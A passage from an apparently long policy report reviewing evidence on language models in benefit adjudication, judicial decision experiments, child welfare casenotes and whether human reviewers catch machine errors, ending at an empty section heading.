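The evidence for the default failure is fairly strong. All four systems showed it even when given the law and the official guidance, and research outside benefits supports this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarises findings that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the text they are given is insufficient, while small ones sometimes abstain or err even when it is sufficient. It adds that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, so an agency can't solve the problem by escalating only the claims with low stated confidence. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Yang and colleagues found that omitting details from a prompt could lower accuracy by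 up to 20 percentage points.

A model may also identify a missing fact and decide anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately checks whether a reply identifies the missing condition and whether it then abstains. Benefit decisions need both. *AbstentionBench* can count a direct answer as an abstention if it includes sufficient caveats. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a claimant whose refusal comes with a caveat still gets no money. SPEC is useful here because a critical gap stops the decision instead of only being mentioned in a refusal.

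The evidence for SPEC, the proposed fix, is weaker. The same team wrote the questions and designed SPEC, and the paper mentions no separate set of questions kept back for a final test. The team made the gaps by deleting facts that the official materials call for, and SPEC looks for gaps by building a checklist from those same materials. A checklist would be unlikely to do badly on this kind of test. In real files, as the researchers acknowledge, information is often ambiguous rather than missing, and people may disagree about whether a fact matters.

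A system also got full marks on an incomplete question for answering "inconclusive", even if it didn't name the fact the researchers had removed. A system that asked the pay-cut claimant about overtime, but never asked whether she objected, would get the same score, but the adjudicator could lose weeks. Other research suggests that models do struggle to ask for the right missing information. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test built on logic and maths problems with a missing piece. Models that could solve the full problems picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time. In MediQ, a similar test with simulated medical consultations, prompting models to ask questions lowered their performance by 11% compared with diagnosing immediately.

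The researchers argue that SPEC's advantage would probably be even greater in practice, because 56% of their test questions were incomplete, while adjudicators in another Colorado study asked for more facts in 87% of claims. This is true against the models with the standard prompt, but not against GPT 5.2 with instructions. If 870 of 1,000 claims were incomplete, and accuracy on complete and incomplete claims stayed the same, SPEC would get 890 right and GPT 5.2 would get 871. SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points to two. The 87% also comes from a sample of people who had quit, so it leaves out simple layoffs and can't be the rate for all claims.

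The study covered only one benefit in one state. Human adjudicators did not answer the same 250 questions, so the study doesn't show whether SPEC is better or worse than they are at noticing missing facts. It also did not test whether adjudicators make better decisions when they use SPEC. Nor does it address claims where the employer never replies and an official must eventually decide who should lose because a fact is missing.

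The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, and nobody seems to have published a retest. GPT 5.2 did better than the other three with the standard prompt, so models of the same generation can differ a lot, and a newer model could be much better or a little worse. The team released its questions, which makes a retest easier, though it can't release the adjudication guides. For now, the study supports the view that a language model given the right law will usually decide too early unless something forces it to check for missing facts. A forced checklist prevented most of these early decisions on tidy, constructed cases, and is promising enough to try on real closed files.

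### Colorado's trial with adjudicators

The other Colorado study, by Magesh and colleagues, did involve officials and real claims, but it tested a different tool, which suggested topics for the adjudicator to follow up and then drafted the questions, without deciding anything. The project began as an experiment. Nextgov/FCW's *Labor Department experiments with AI in unemployment systems* (2024) reported that it would use past claims and was not meant to produce a system for live use.

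Claimants' records had to stay inside the labour department's secure computing environment, which ruled out models that run on an outside company's servers. The team therefore trained a small open model, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. An agency with similar rules may be unable to use the strongest models, so its staff won't automatically benefit when those models improve.

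In the trial, eight adjudicators each wrote questions for ten old claims a week, with the tool one week and without it the next. All 200 claims involved workers who had quit, and four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. Six senior staff and quality reviewers compared the drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. They finished some simple claims faster, but on complicated ones they spent the time saved editing the draft. When they followed up, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. The reviewers showed no clear preference for either set of drafts.

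The tool would have looked like a success if the trial had not included a group of adjudicators who worked without it. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that adjudicators had originally sent to claimants in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. This difference is based on only 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper says at one point that the tool "significantly outperformed" the historical questions. Reviewers also preferred the unaided group's questions to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Adjudicators in that group may have been more skilled than average, since managers helped choose them, or more careful, since they had no backlog and knew that someone would check their work.

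The trial found one possible benefit. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with it, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. This could matter when an agency has to hire many new staff in a recession. But the finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers identified from the adjudicators' own survey answers.

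Officials spend most of the weeks of fact-finding waiting for replies rather than drafting questions. A tool could shorten the wait if better questions meant fewer rounds of letters, but the trial could not measure that because nobody sent the questions. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, a page by Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, calls the system a "tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado". The published results don't support that description. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* is more accurate in saying the project stood out for its commitment to evidence and evaluation.

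### Nevada, New Hampshire and Utah

Other states have gone further with less published evidence. Nevada had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals outstanding when it chose a Google system in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The tool reads the documents from an appeal hearing, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling. The referee who held the hearing must approve the draft.

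The state did test the tool before launching it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and failed to gather information from all the documents in old appeals. The agency's director said it had fixed both problems, but getting accurate rulings had taken much longer than expected. To its credit, the state delayed the launch because of this. By March it was planning to start within weeks, and it doesn't seem to have published any results since.

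Nevada's contract requires state workers to judge the tool's decisions correct 90% of the time. That target could hide the failure the Stanford team found. If 100 of 1,000 appeals lacked a necessary fact, a tool could meet the target by ruling correctly on 873 of the other 900 and recognising only 27 of the 100 gaps. The agency also planned a committee to monitor the system for hallucinations and bias, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, but a ruling free of both can still be premature. Gaps may be rarer on appeal, because both sides have had a chance to give evidence at a hearing. The state could check whether the tool recognises them by reporting accuracy separately for old cases in which the referee had needed more evidence.

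The promised time savings are also uncertain. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for a person. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal could take longer than before. Complicated appeals could still be much quicker if the referee can check a ruling in half an hour without rereading everything.

New Hampshire's assistant collects facts at the start of a claim. In Route Fifty's *New Hampshire’s benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025), Richard Lavers, a senior official at the state's employment agency, says the old form made people choose from fixed lists of answers. The new system, which uses Google's Gemini, asks them what happened when they lost their job and follows up with questions based on state law. It also questions the employer, then gives a human adjudicator a summary with links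 to the original answers. Lavers expected it to be in use by the middle of 2025. It was still in testing that June, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America’s Unemployment Safety Net?*, and the state doesn't seem to have published results.

Asking the claimant for missing facts is a better use of a language model than drafting the decision, because she can supply them while she is still filling in the form. Magesh and colleagues suggest the same use for their own tool. An unnecessary question wastes a minute, but leaving out a necessary one is worse because the summary may then hide the gap. To test for this, New Hampshire could take closed claims in which an adjudicator had to go back for more information, give the assistant only the original answers, and count how often it asks for the fact that turned out to matter.

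Utah put a similar Gemini assistant into live use in early 2026, according to its contractor's press release, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). The contractor, Novatio Solutions, says the project went from concept to production in nine weeks and has made adjudication faster, but it gives no figures for the speedup. Patrick Frost, who works on the state's unemployment programme, says in the release only that the project "has the potential" to reduce follow-up calls to claimants. Utah could check this by comparing the number of calls per claim before and after the launch.

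## Language models compared with judges and child welfare caseworkers

The Colorado questions about unemployment benefits tested whether language models notice that a file is incomplete. Even with a complete file, an official may have to judge whether an excuse is good enough or whether a child is safe at home. The best-known experiments on how models make such judgements use court cases, because researchers had already given the same cases to real judges.

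### A war crimes appeal

In the original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge received one of four versions of the case. A precedent (an earlier ruling) either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the case documents included a legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

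The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had expected it to matter more. Judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. With only about 15 judges per defendant, the true difference could be from roughly 15 to 75 points. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like. The precedent was weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law.

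Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, report the opposite for 91 students at elite American law schools, whose decisions depended on the precedent, while sympathy made little difference.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that the model followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

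Their blog summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Anthropic's Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that this tendency is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. An experiment on one model can't show that. GPT-4o may have learned an idealised picture of judging from textbooks and published opinions, or OpenAI may have trained it to respect the law. A company could change either kind of training without changing the architecture.

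### A car accident under a rule and a standard

In the other experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute, about a car accident. Both parties lived in the same state and the accident happened in another, so the judge had to choose which state's law to apply.

Half the versions placed the court in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others placed it in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers read that standard as requiring the law of the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions with seven or eight judges each.

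In *Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up by Posner and Saran, language models decided the same case. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports the scores.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 made no mistakes under either the rule or the standard. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account, reports that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the model. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges either. The popular claim that judges respond to sympathy and models don't therefore rests mainly on the war crimes case, which involved 31 judges.

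### More lawful or less wise

On one reading, these results support automation. Two people with the same claim should get the same answer, but disability judges in the same office often give different ones. A model that applied the law correctly every time would be fairer to claimants and easier for their lawyers to predict.

GPT-5's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the 52% comes from 61 different people, while running GPT-5 many times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly. The fairer comparison is between different models. Their scores range from 50% to 100%, so an agency that changed suppliers could get different results in its cases under the same law.

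The other interpretation is that judges were responding to something the models missed. Posner defended this view in an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said the models decided like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges may have learned when following a precedent strictly would produce an injustice, and models may not learn this from published opinions because judges often leave out their real motives.

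The comparison with students is only suggestive. Students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as not knowing how to run a hearing or assess a witness, but following precedent too closely may not be one of them. Posner also objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. That is a fair worry, but it also applies to the judges in the war crimes case, none of whom wrote that the defendant's character had affected the outcome.

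### When departing from the law is just a mistake

GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50% of its decisions, and the judges did so in 52% of theirs. A low score is not by itself evidence of nuanced judgment, because GPT-4.1 also scored low and is not thought to have superior wisdom.

A person who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score 50%, because that rule gives the right answer in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Many judges seem to have leaned toward this rule. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) found that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide as the older rule would have required. They may have preferred that result, misunderstood the law, or fallen back on habit. According to the report of Posner's lecture, some judges made plain factual or legal errors.

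In *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), an earlier version of the accident study, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. The 2023 summary calls this a pro-plaintiff bias, but the judges may have thought the cap was unjust. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't separate the form of the law from its content. A judge who disliked a state's law had a reason to avoid it under either the rule or the standard.

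Some departures are much harder to defend. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski and colleagues, 2015), which the researchers describe on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports an experiment in which judges decided whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. Judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when the challenger was a man arrested for a violent crime. The ruling would cover all inmates, as the judges knew, so the right answer could not depend on which one had sued.

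Discretion to make exceptions to a rule is valuable only if the official picks the right cases. Suppose a rule gives an unjust result in 5 of 100 cases. An official who always follows it produces 5 unjust results. A colleague who makes exceptions in 4 of those 5 cases, but also in 10 of the other 95 because he likes the claimants, produces 11. If he cut the needless exceptions to 2, he would produce 3, fewer than the official who always follows the rule.

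The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports both readings. A model that followed precedent would have kept upholding full repayment. Human judges were able to change course, but they did so only in 2019, after upholding full repayment for years.

### Why the type of legal question matters

When a rule fixes the outcome and the law gives an official no power to make exceptions, her job is to follow the rule. If the rule is cruel, a court or legislature should change it for everyone. An official who quietly bends it will tend to help the people she happens to find sympathetic. For decisions like these, the evidence that newer models apply the law reliably counts in their favour.

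A standard such as "good cause" is different because the official has to weigh the circumstances to apply it. GPT-5 got a perfect score in the South Dakota cases, but the researchers had designed the facts so that the standard had one correct answer. The score is therefore weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a case like Colm's, where no correct answer has been set for whether to accept his excuse for missing his medical examination.

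Sympathy was also legally irrelevant in both experiments, so they tested whether the decision-maker ignores facts that shouldn't count. Discretion mostly requires giving relevant facts their proper weight. A model that ignores a war crimes defendant's character might still give weight to Colm's back pain, since health matters under official guidance. A better test would change the arrival date of his letter in some copies of the file, which should affect the decision, and the letter's politeness in others, which should not.

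Some research suggests that models could do reasonably well on such a test. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments, which found that some models' judgements about whether someone had broken a rule depended on its wording and purpose in much the same way as people's did. For example, a claimant who turns up for a medical examination but leaves before it starts has arguably obeyed the words "must attend" while defeating the rule's purpose.

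*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2026) found that models also reproduce some surprising features of how ordinary people judge reasonableness. In negligence cases, for example, laypeople care more about what others normally do than about costs and benefits. This is relevant to Colm because officials in Northern Ireland ask what a reasonable person would have done. But Arbel warns that a model's answers can depend on how the prompt is worded, and a model that reproduces the average opinion may still misjudge an unusual claimant.

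*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article, argues that any computer can produce words that look like a ruling, but that supporters of language models haven't explained what would make those words a legitimate act of legal interpretation. Test scores can't resolve this objection, but it has less force when a judge or official makes the decision and uses the model for other work.

There is good evidence that AI can help judges who still decide cases themselves. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, some of whom received an assistant built on GPT-4 that searched Pakistani laws and rulings. Access alone had little effect. Judges who also attended six lectures on how to use the assistant well used it far more often, and districts with a moderate share of these judges resolved about 6.3% more cases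 a year. The appeal rate fell slightly. An automated quality check, which two Pakistani lawyers validated, rated the trained judges' rulings better in 59% of comparisons, against 42% for the control group. The trial doesn't show that the assistant could have decided the cases itself, because the judges made the decisions.

### What a model found in child welfare casenotes

Child protection caseworkers have far more discretion than a judge choosing between two states' laws. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that suspected it was staying involved with some families for too long. Some of the researchers were practitioners at the agency.

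When a family needs continuing supervision, the caseworker spends the first month assessing the family and then writes a Service Plan with them. The plan sets long-term objectives and shorter-term activities, usually with a brief reason. In one example, the objective is for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way. The activity is learning to control anger, assigned to one person because the children have seen physical aggression at home. The caseworker then records visits, discussions and services in casenotes.

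The researchers used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by topic, to find themes that appeared in both the plans and the notes. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to pick out the notes that contained information about a family's goals, and checked its results by labelling the same notes by hand. Next, they used Llama to identify which themes appeared in the relevant notes and which in the others. The records were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the team used models it could run locally.

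The tools could flag progress towards a goal or a departure from the plan, which might remind a busy caseworker of something she had missed. But they failed to detect developments in a case that required discretionary judgement and social work training to recognise. The practitioners wanted help with these cases so that they could deal with serious concerns early.

The conflict example suggests why the two tasks differ so much. Suppose the notes show that the father attended eight of ten anger-management sessions. A model can match this to the planned activity and report progress. Judging whether the objective has been met is harder. The caseworker may have noticed over several visits that the mother goes quiet whenever he enters the room, changed her mind about what this meant after talking to a teacher, and discussed it with her supervisor. Her judgement develops through those conversations,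 and the notes may record only parts of it.

The study closely analyses one agency's documents, so it is good evidence about what these tools could extract from real casenotes. It is weaker evidence about discretion, because Llama was asked to label notes, not to decide whether to close a case. Moon and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that language models "cannot and should not" replace the judgement of frontline staff. One study of one language model can't establish that they cannot, and whether they should depends partly on values.

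Better prompts or a newer model might improve the results. Llama 3.1 was already old when the study appeared, and a stronger model that read a family's whole file in order might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single note. But it could not recover an observation that nobody wrote down. The agency could test whether the model or the records are the problem by giving the same notes to experienced caseworkers who have never met the family. A better model could help if the caseworkers spot worrying cases that the model missed, but if they miss them too, the records don't contain enough information.

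### When models interpret the same text differently

Agencies can also learn from giving the same text to several models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Disagree*, using 1,260 public comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. US agencies must consider such comments before finalising a rule, so a summary that leaves out an argument can affect what officials think the public said.

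Four models recorded whether each comment supported the proposal and described its main argument in a word or two. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the prompt and compared the models' answers about support with people's labels for 150 comments. The table gives averages across the five prompts.

| Model | Support or opposition identified correctly | Number of different arguments listed |
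|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 |

The models were about equally good at identifying whether comments expressed support or opposition, with Mistral slightly ahead. An agency that tested only this would have missed that Mistral sorted the comments into the fewest arguments and that the models' lists of arguments had very little in common. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of labels on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.03 between different models, which is the score for two lists of 200 labels that share 12. It was 0.13 when the same model was given different prompts.

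The models disagreed less than these figures suggest, because "cost" and "expense" count as different labels. Each model also had to choose one main argument, even when a comment contained several. If one model reported Colm's late letter and another his difficulty with the bus, both would be correct, but an official who saw only one answer would miss the other reason. Asking the models for every reason would remove some of this disagreement and take almost no extra work.

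The researchers also gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories that experts had written for the same comments. The deepest disagreements, in which the four models chose three or four different themes, became much less visible. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. This is plausible for public comments, where an unexpected argument may be the most valuable. A fixed list is more appropriate for benefit claims because the law supplies many of the categories. However, models that agree on a category can still miss the detail that makes a case unusual.

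They propose using disagreement to decide where people should look. If four models interpret a statement in three ways, it probably deserves a careful human reading. Agreement is less informative. A human reader who saw the models' labels on a sample of 40 comments could revise her own, and her revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had offered. She was only one reader, and another might have contributed less. Agreement was also a poor guide in the unemployment study, where all four systems usually missed the gaps under the standard prompt. An agency that sent officials only the claims on which its models disagreed would have missed many of those errors.

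Before relying on disagreement in this way, an agency could run several models on closed claims that two or more experienced officials had decided independently. If the models split on the same claims as the officials, their disagreement is a sign that a case is hard. The agency should also look at the claims on which the models agreed with each other but the officials disagreed with them, because its new system would never send those claims to a person.

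## Experiments on whether officials catch a machine's errors

Governments often answer criticism of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision, as the Home Office does about its asylum tools and the VA does about disability claims. This is reassuring only if the person improves on the machine's output, which depends on how many mistakes she corrects and how many correct results she wrongly changes.

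Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them (10%) wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of the errors, but they also wrongly overturn 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 errors. The agency ends up with 105 errors (10.5%), slightly more than without review. The review also takes about 167 hours of staff time, at ten minutes a claim.

More generally, if the machine's error rate is *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct outputs, the final error rate is

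*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, so the same reviewers can reduce errors with one program and add them with another. These reviewers would cut the error rate from 30% of claims to 21.5%, but would raise it from 5% to 7.75%. An agency that buys a more accurate program may therefore find that its reviewers add more errors than they correct, unless they also become more careful about overruling it.

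The formula gives every error the same weight. If the 40 corrected errors were false accusations of fraud and the 45 new ones were small overpayments, the review would still be worthwhile.

### Caseworkers given right and wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how people respond to correct and incorrect advice from a chatbot. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on mistakes that government auditors find in real cases.

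Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question in advance, and they gave each caseworker a fixed mixture, from 53% to 100% correct. The results therefore don't depend on how good any particular model was in 2025.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. They got 57% right with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct), 73% with the middle group (80–93%), and 76% with the most accurate (96–100%). The suggestions did not slow them down, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

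Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, but they used their own judgement and scored about 20 percentage points lower. This result counts against the expectation that people will improve a good machine's answers. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust. Inattention may also have contributed, since 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check.

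The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was practically zero, at 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement with the suggestions did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

The 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion show how much the advice mattered. The last column is calculated from the others.

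| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | about 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | about 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | about 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | about 36% |

On easy questions, a chatbot that is right with probability *p* would give caseworkers an accuracy of 85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*) percent, which is above 75 percent only if *p* is more than about 0.81. On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps, because caseworkers had little knowledge for its wrong answers to override.

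The contrast between easy and hard questions is probably somewhat exaggerated. Only four questions were easy, and the researchers sorted most questions by how well the unaided group had done on them. If that group got lucky on a question, it counted as easy, and the other groups would have looked less accurate on it even if the suggestions had no effect.

The accuracy of real chatbots falls within the range the experiment covered. Nava, a company that builds public-service technology, made a chatbot for caseworkers that got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a sample that the researchers rewrote as open-ended questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 76.93%, on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which uses a different set of food stamp questions. A chatbot this accurate should help with hard questions. Whether it also helps with easy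 ones depends on whether it makes most of its mistakes on hard ones, which an average score doesn't show.

The trial used prepared suggestions, not live answers from Nava's chatbot, though summaries of this research can make it sound like a test of that product. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says that a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles demonstrated that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. If this refers to the same trial, the 40% is a relative gain, from 49% to about 70% correct. The pilot did use the real chatbot, and staff tended to use it less over time. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own summary by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, says the gains were largest for newer staff, whereas Gosciak and colleagues found that years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

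Across all 35 questions, *c* is 18.5% and *w* is 27.1%, so by the formula, caseworkers reviewing a chatbot with a 10% error rate would get about 33% of answers wrong. This estimate is too high for most government offices, because benefits officials get more training in the rules than these caseworkers and can look things up, which the researchers had asked participants not to do.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), another experiment with a language model, reports the same pattern. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71% after they interacted with the model, but the model alone scored 75%. The researchers had predicted that the people would beat it. On average, the probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, somewhat higher than the model's accuracy.

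### How a biased machine influences people who don't defer to it

One purpose of human oversight is to stop discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it works in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals then compared 12 pairs of these people's profiles and chose whom they would hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

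A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women over men. With the fair model that bias disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias in favour of Germans.

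The professionals chose the applicant with the clearly better grade from the model only about 55% of the time. They would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But even a slight influence is enough to do harm when it always favours the same group. If officials choose between an equally good man and woman 10,000 times, and a biased tool raises the chance of picking the man from 50% to 55%, they will pick about 5,500 men and 4,500 women, though no single decision will look like blind obedience to the tool.

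The paper also concludes that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. The data support this less well. People who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but the effect was about equally strong in all three groups, including the group with no AI. The fair model seems neither to have helped the professionals act on their existing prejudices nor to have stopped them.

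Hiring someone to do sums is very different from deciding whether Colm had good cause to miss his examination, and the rewards were only a few euros. But the study has the largest sample of working professionals in this section, and its main result is a problem for any agency that relies on reviewers to correct a biased score. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

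In earlier experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge a teacher's performance using a prediction that contradicted the other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers reported no automation bias. However, participants could still have trusted both too much.

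In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. They did not find it in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, run shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may return as memories fade, but civil servants may instead be less prone to it than the public. The OECD lists both automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI, and says more research is needed.

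Selective adherence is a problem for review because it affects which errors people catch. A reviewer tends to question a result that surprises her and accept one that fits her expectations. A risk score trained on her office's old investigations will often match her expectations, and its unfair flags will be the ones that look most reasonable to her.

### What makes review more likely to work

Reviewers need time to catch a machine's errors. The policy scholar Ben Green said that people who check automated bans of Gmail accounts have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Government reviewers often work under similar pressure, and targets can make it worse because disagreeing with the machine usually takes longer than agreeing.

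An official who must finish 60 cases in a seven-hour day might need five minutes to agree with the machine but 40 to overrule it, because she has to find evidence and write reasons. She could overrule it in only three cases and still finish. If the machine got 10% of cases wrong, six of her 60 would contain errors, and she couldn't correct them all and meet the target even if she noticed every one. None of the experiments above imposed a target like this, so they don't show how much it would reduce corrections, but it is hard to doubt that it would reduce them.

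The reviewer also needs the original file. In an opinion article for Policy Options, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart describe how Canada's immigration department refused an application for permanent residence because the applicant's job duties did not match the experience she claimed. An AI tool had made up the duties. An official comparing them with her application should have caught the error. The department classes AI that summarises or produces documents as low risk, and AI that informs decision-makers as medium risk. Tusikov and Haggart object that this distinction does not hold when officials base decisions on the documents, as they did here.

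Authority to disagree depends partly on formal power, which the NEH's acting chair lacked in practice when he objected to ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling grants. It also depends on what staff believe their employer wants. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants, who saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out to be right. Without this feedback, officials can't learn which kinds of output to distrust.

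A machine could help by showing how uncertain it is about each case. Officials who know only that it is 90% accurate overall can't tell which cases to check. A useful confidence score has to be calibrated, meaning that the machine is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which confidence scores did not improve accuracy because people and the model made similar mistakes. They also caution that general warnings may reduce trust in correct answers. They prefer exact quotations from the policy manual, which let a caseworker check the answer, but they were still testing whether the quotations improve accuracy.

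Tusikov and Haggart argue that officials who rely on AI will lose the expertise they need to catch its errors. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements. The loss could take years to appear, so an assessment of 45 questions is far too short to detect it. Agencies can also lose skill when experienced people leave. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, describes how Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews for food stamps and Medicaid with online forms and a call centre. Call-centre staff were too inexperienced for the complex cases, and refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. An agency that relies on human review while cutting experienced staff could end up in the same position.

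### Whether a promise of human review makes things worse

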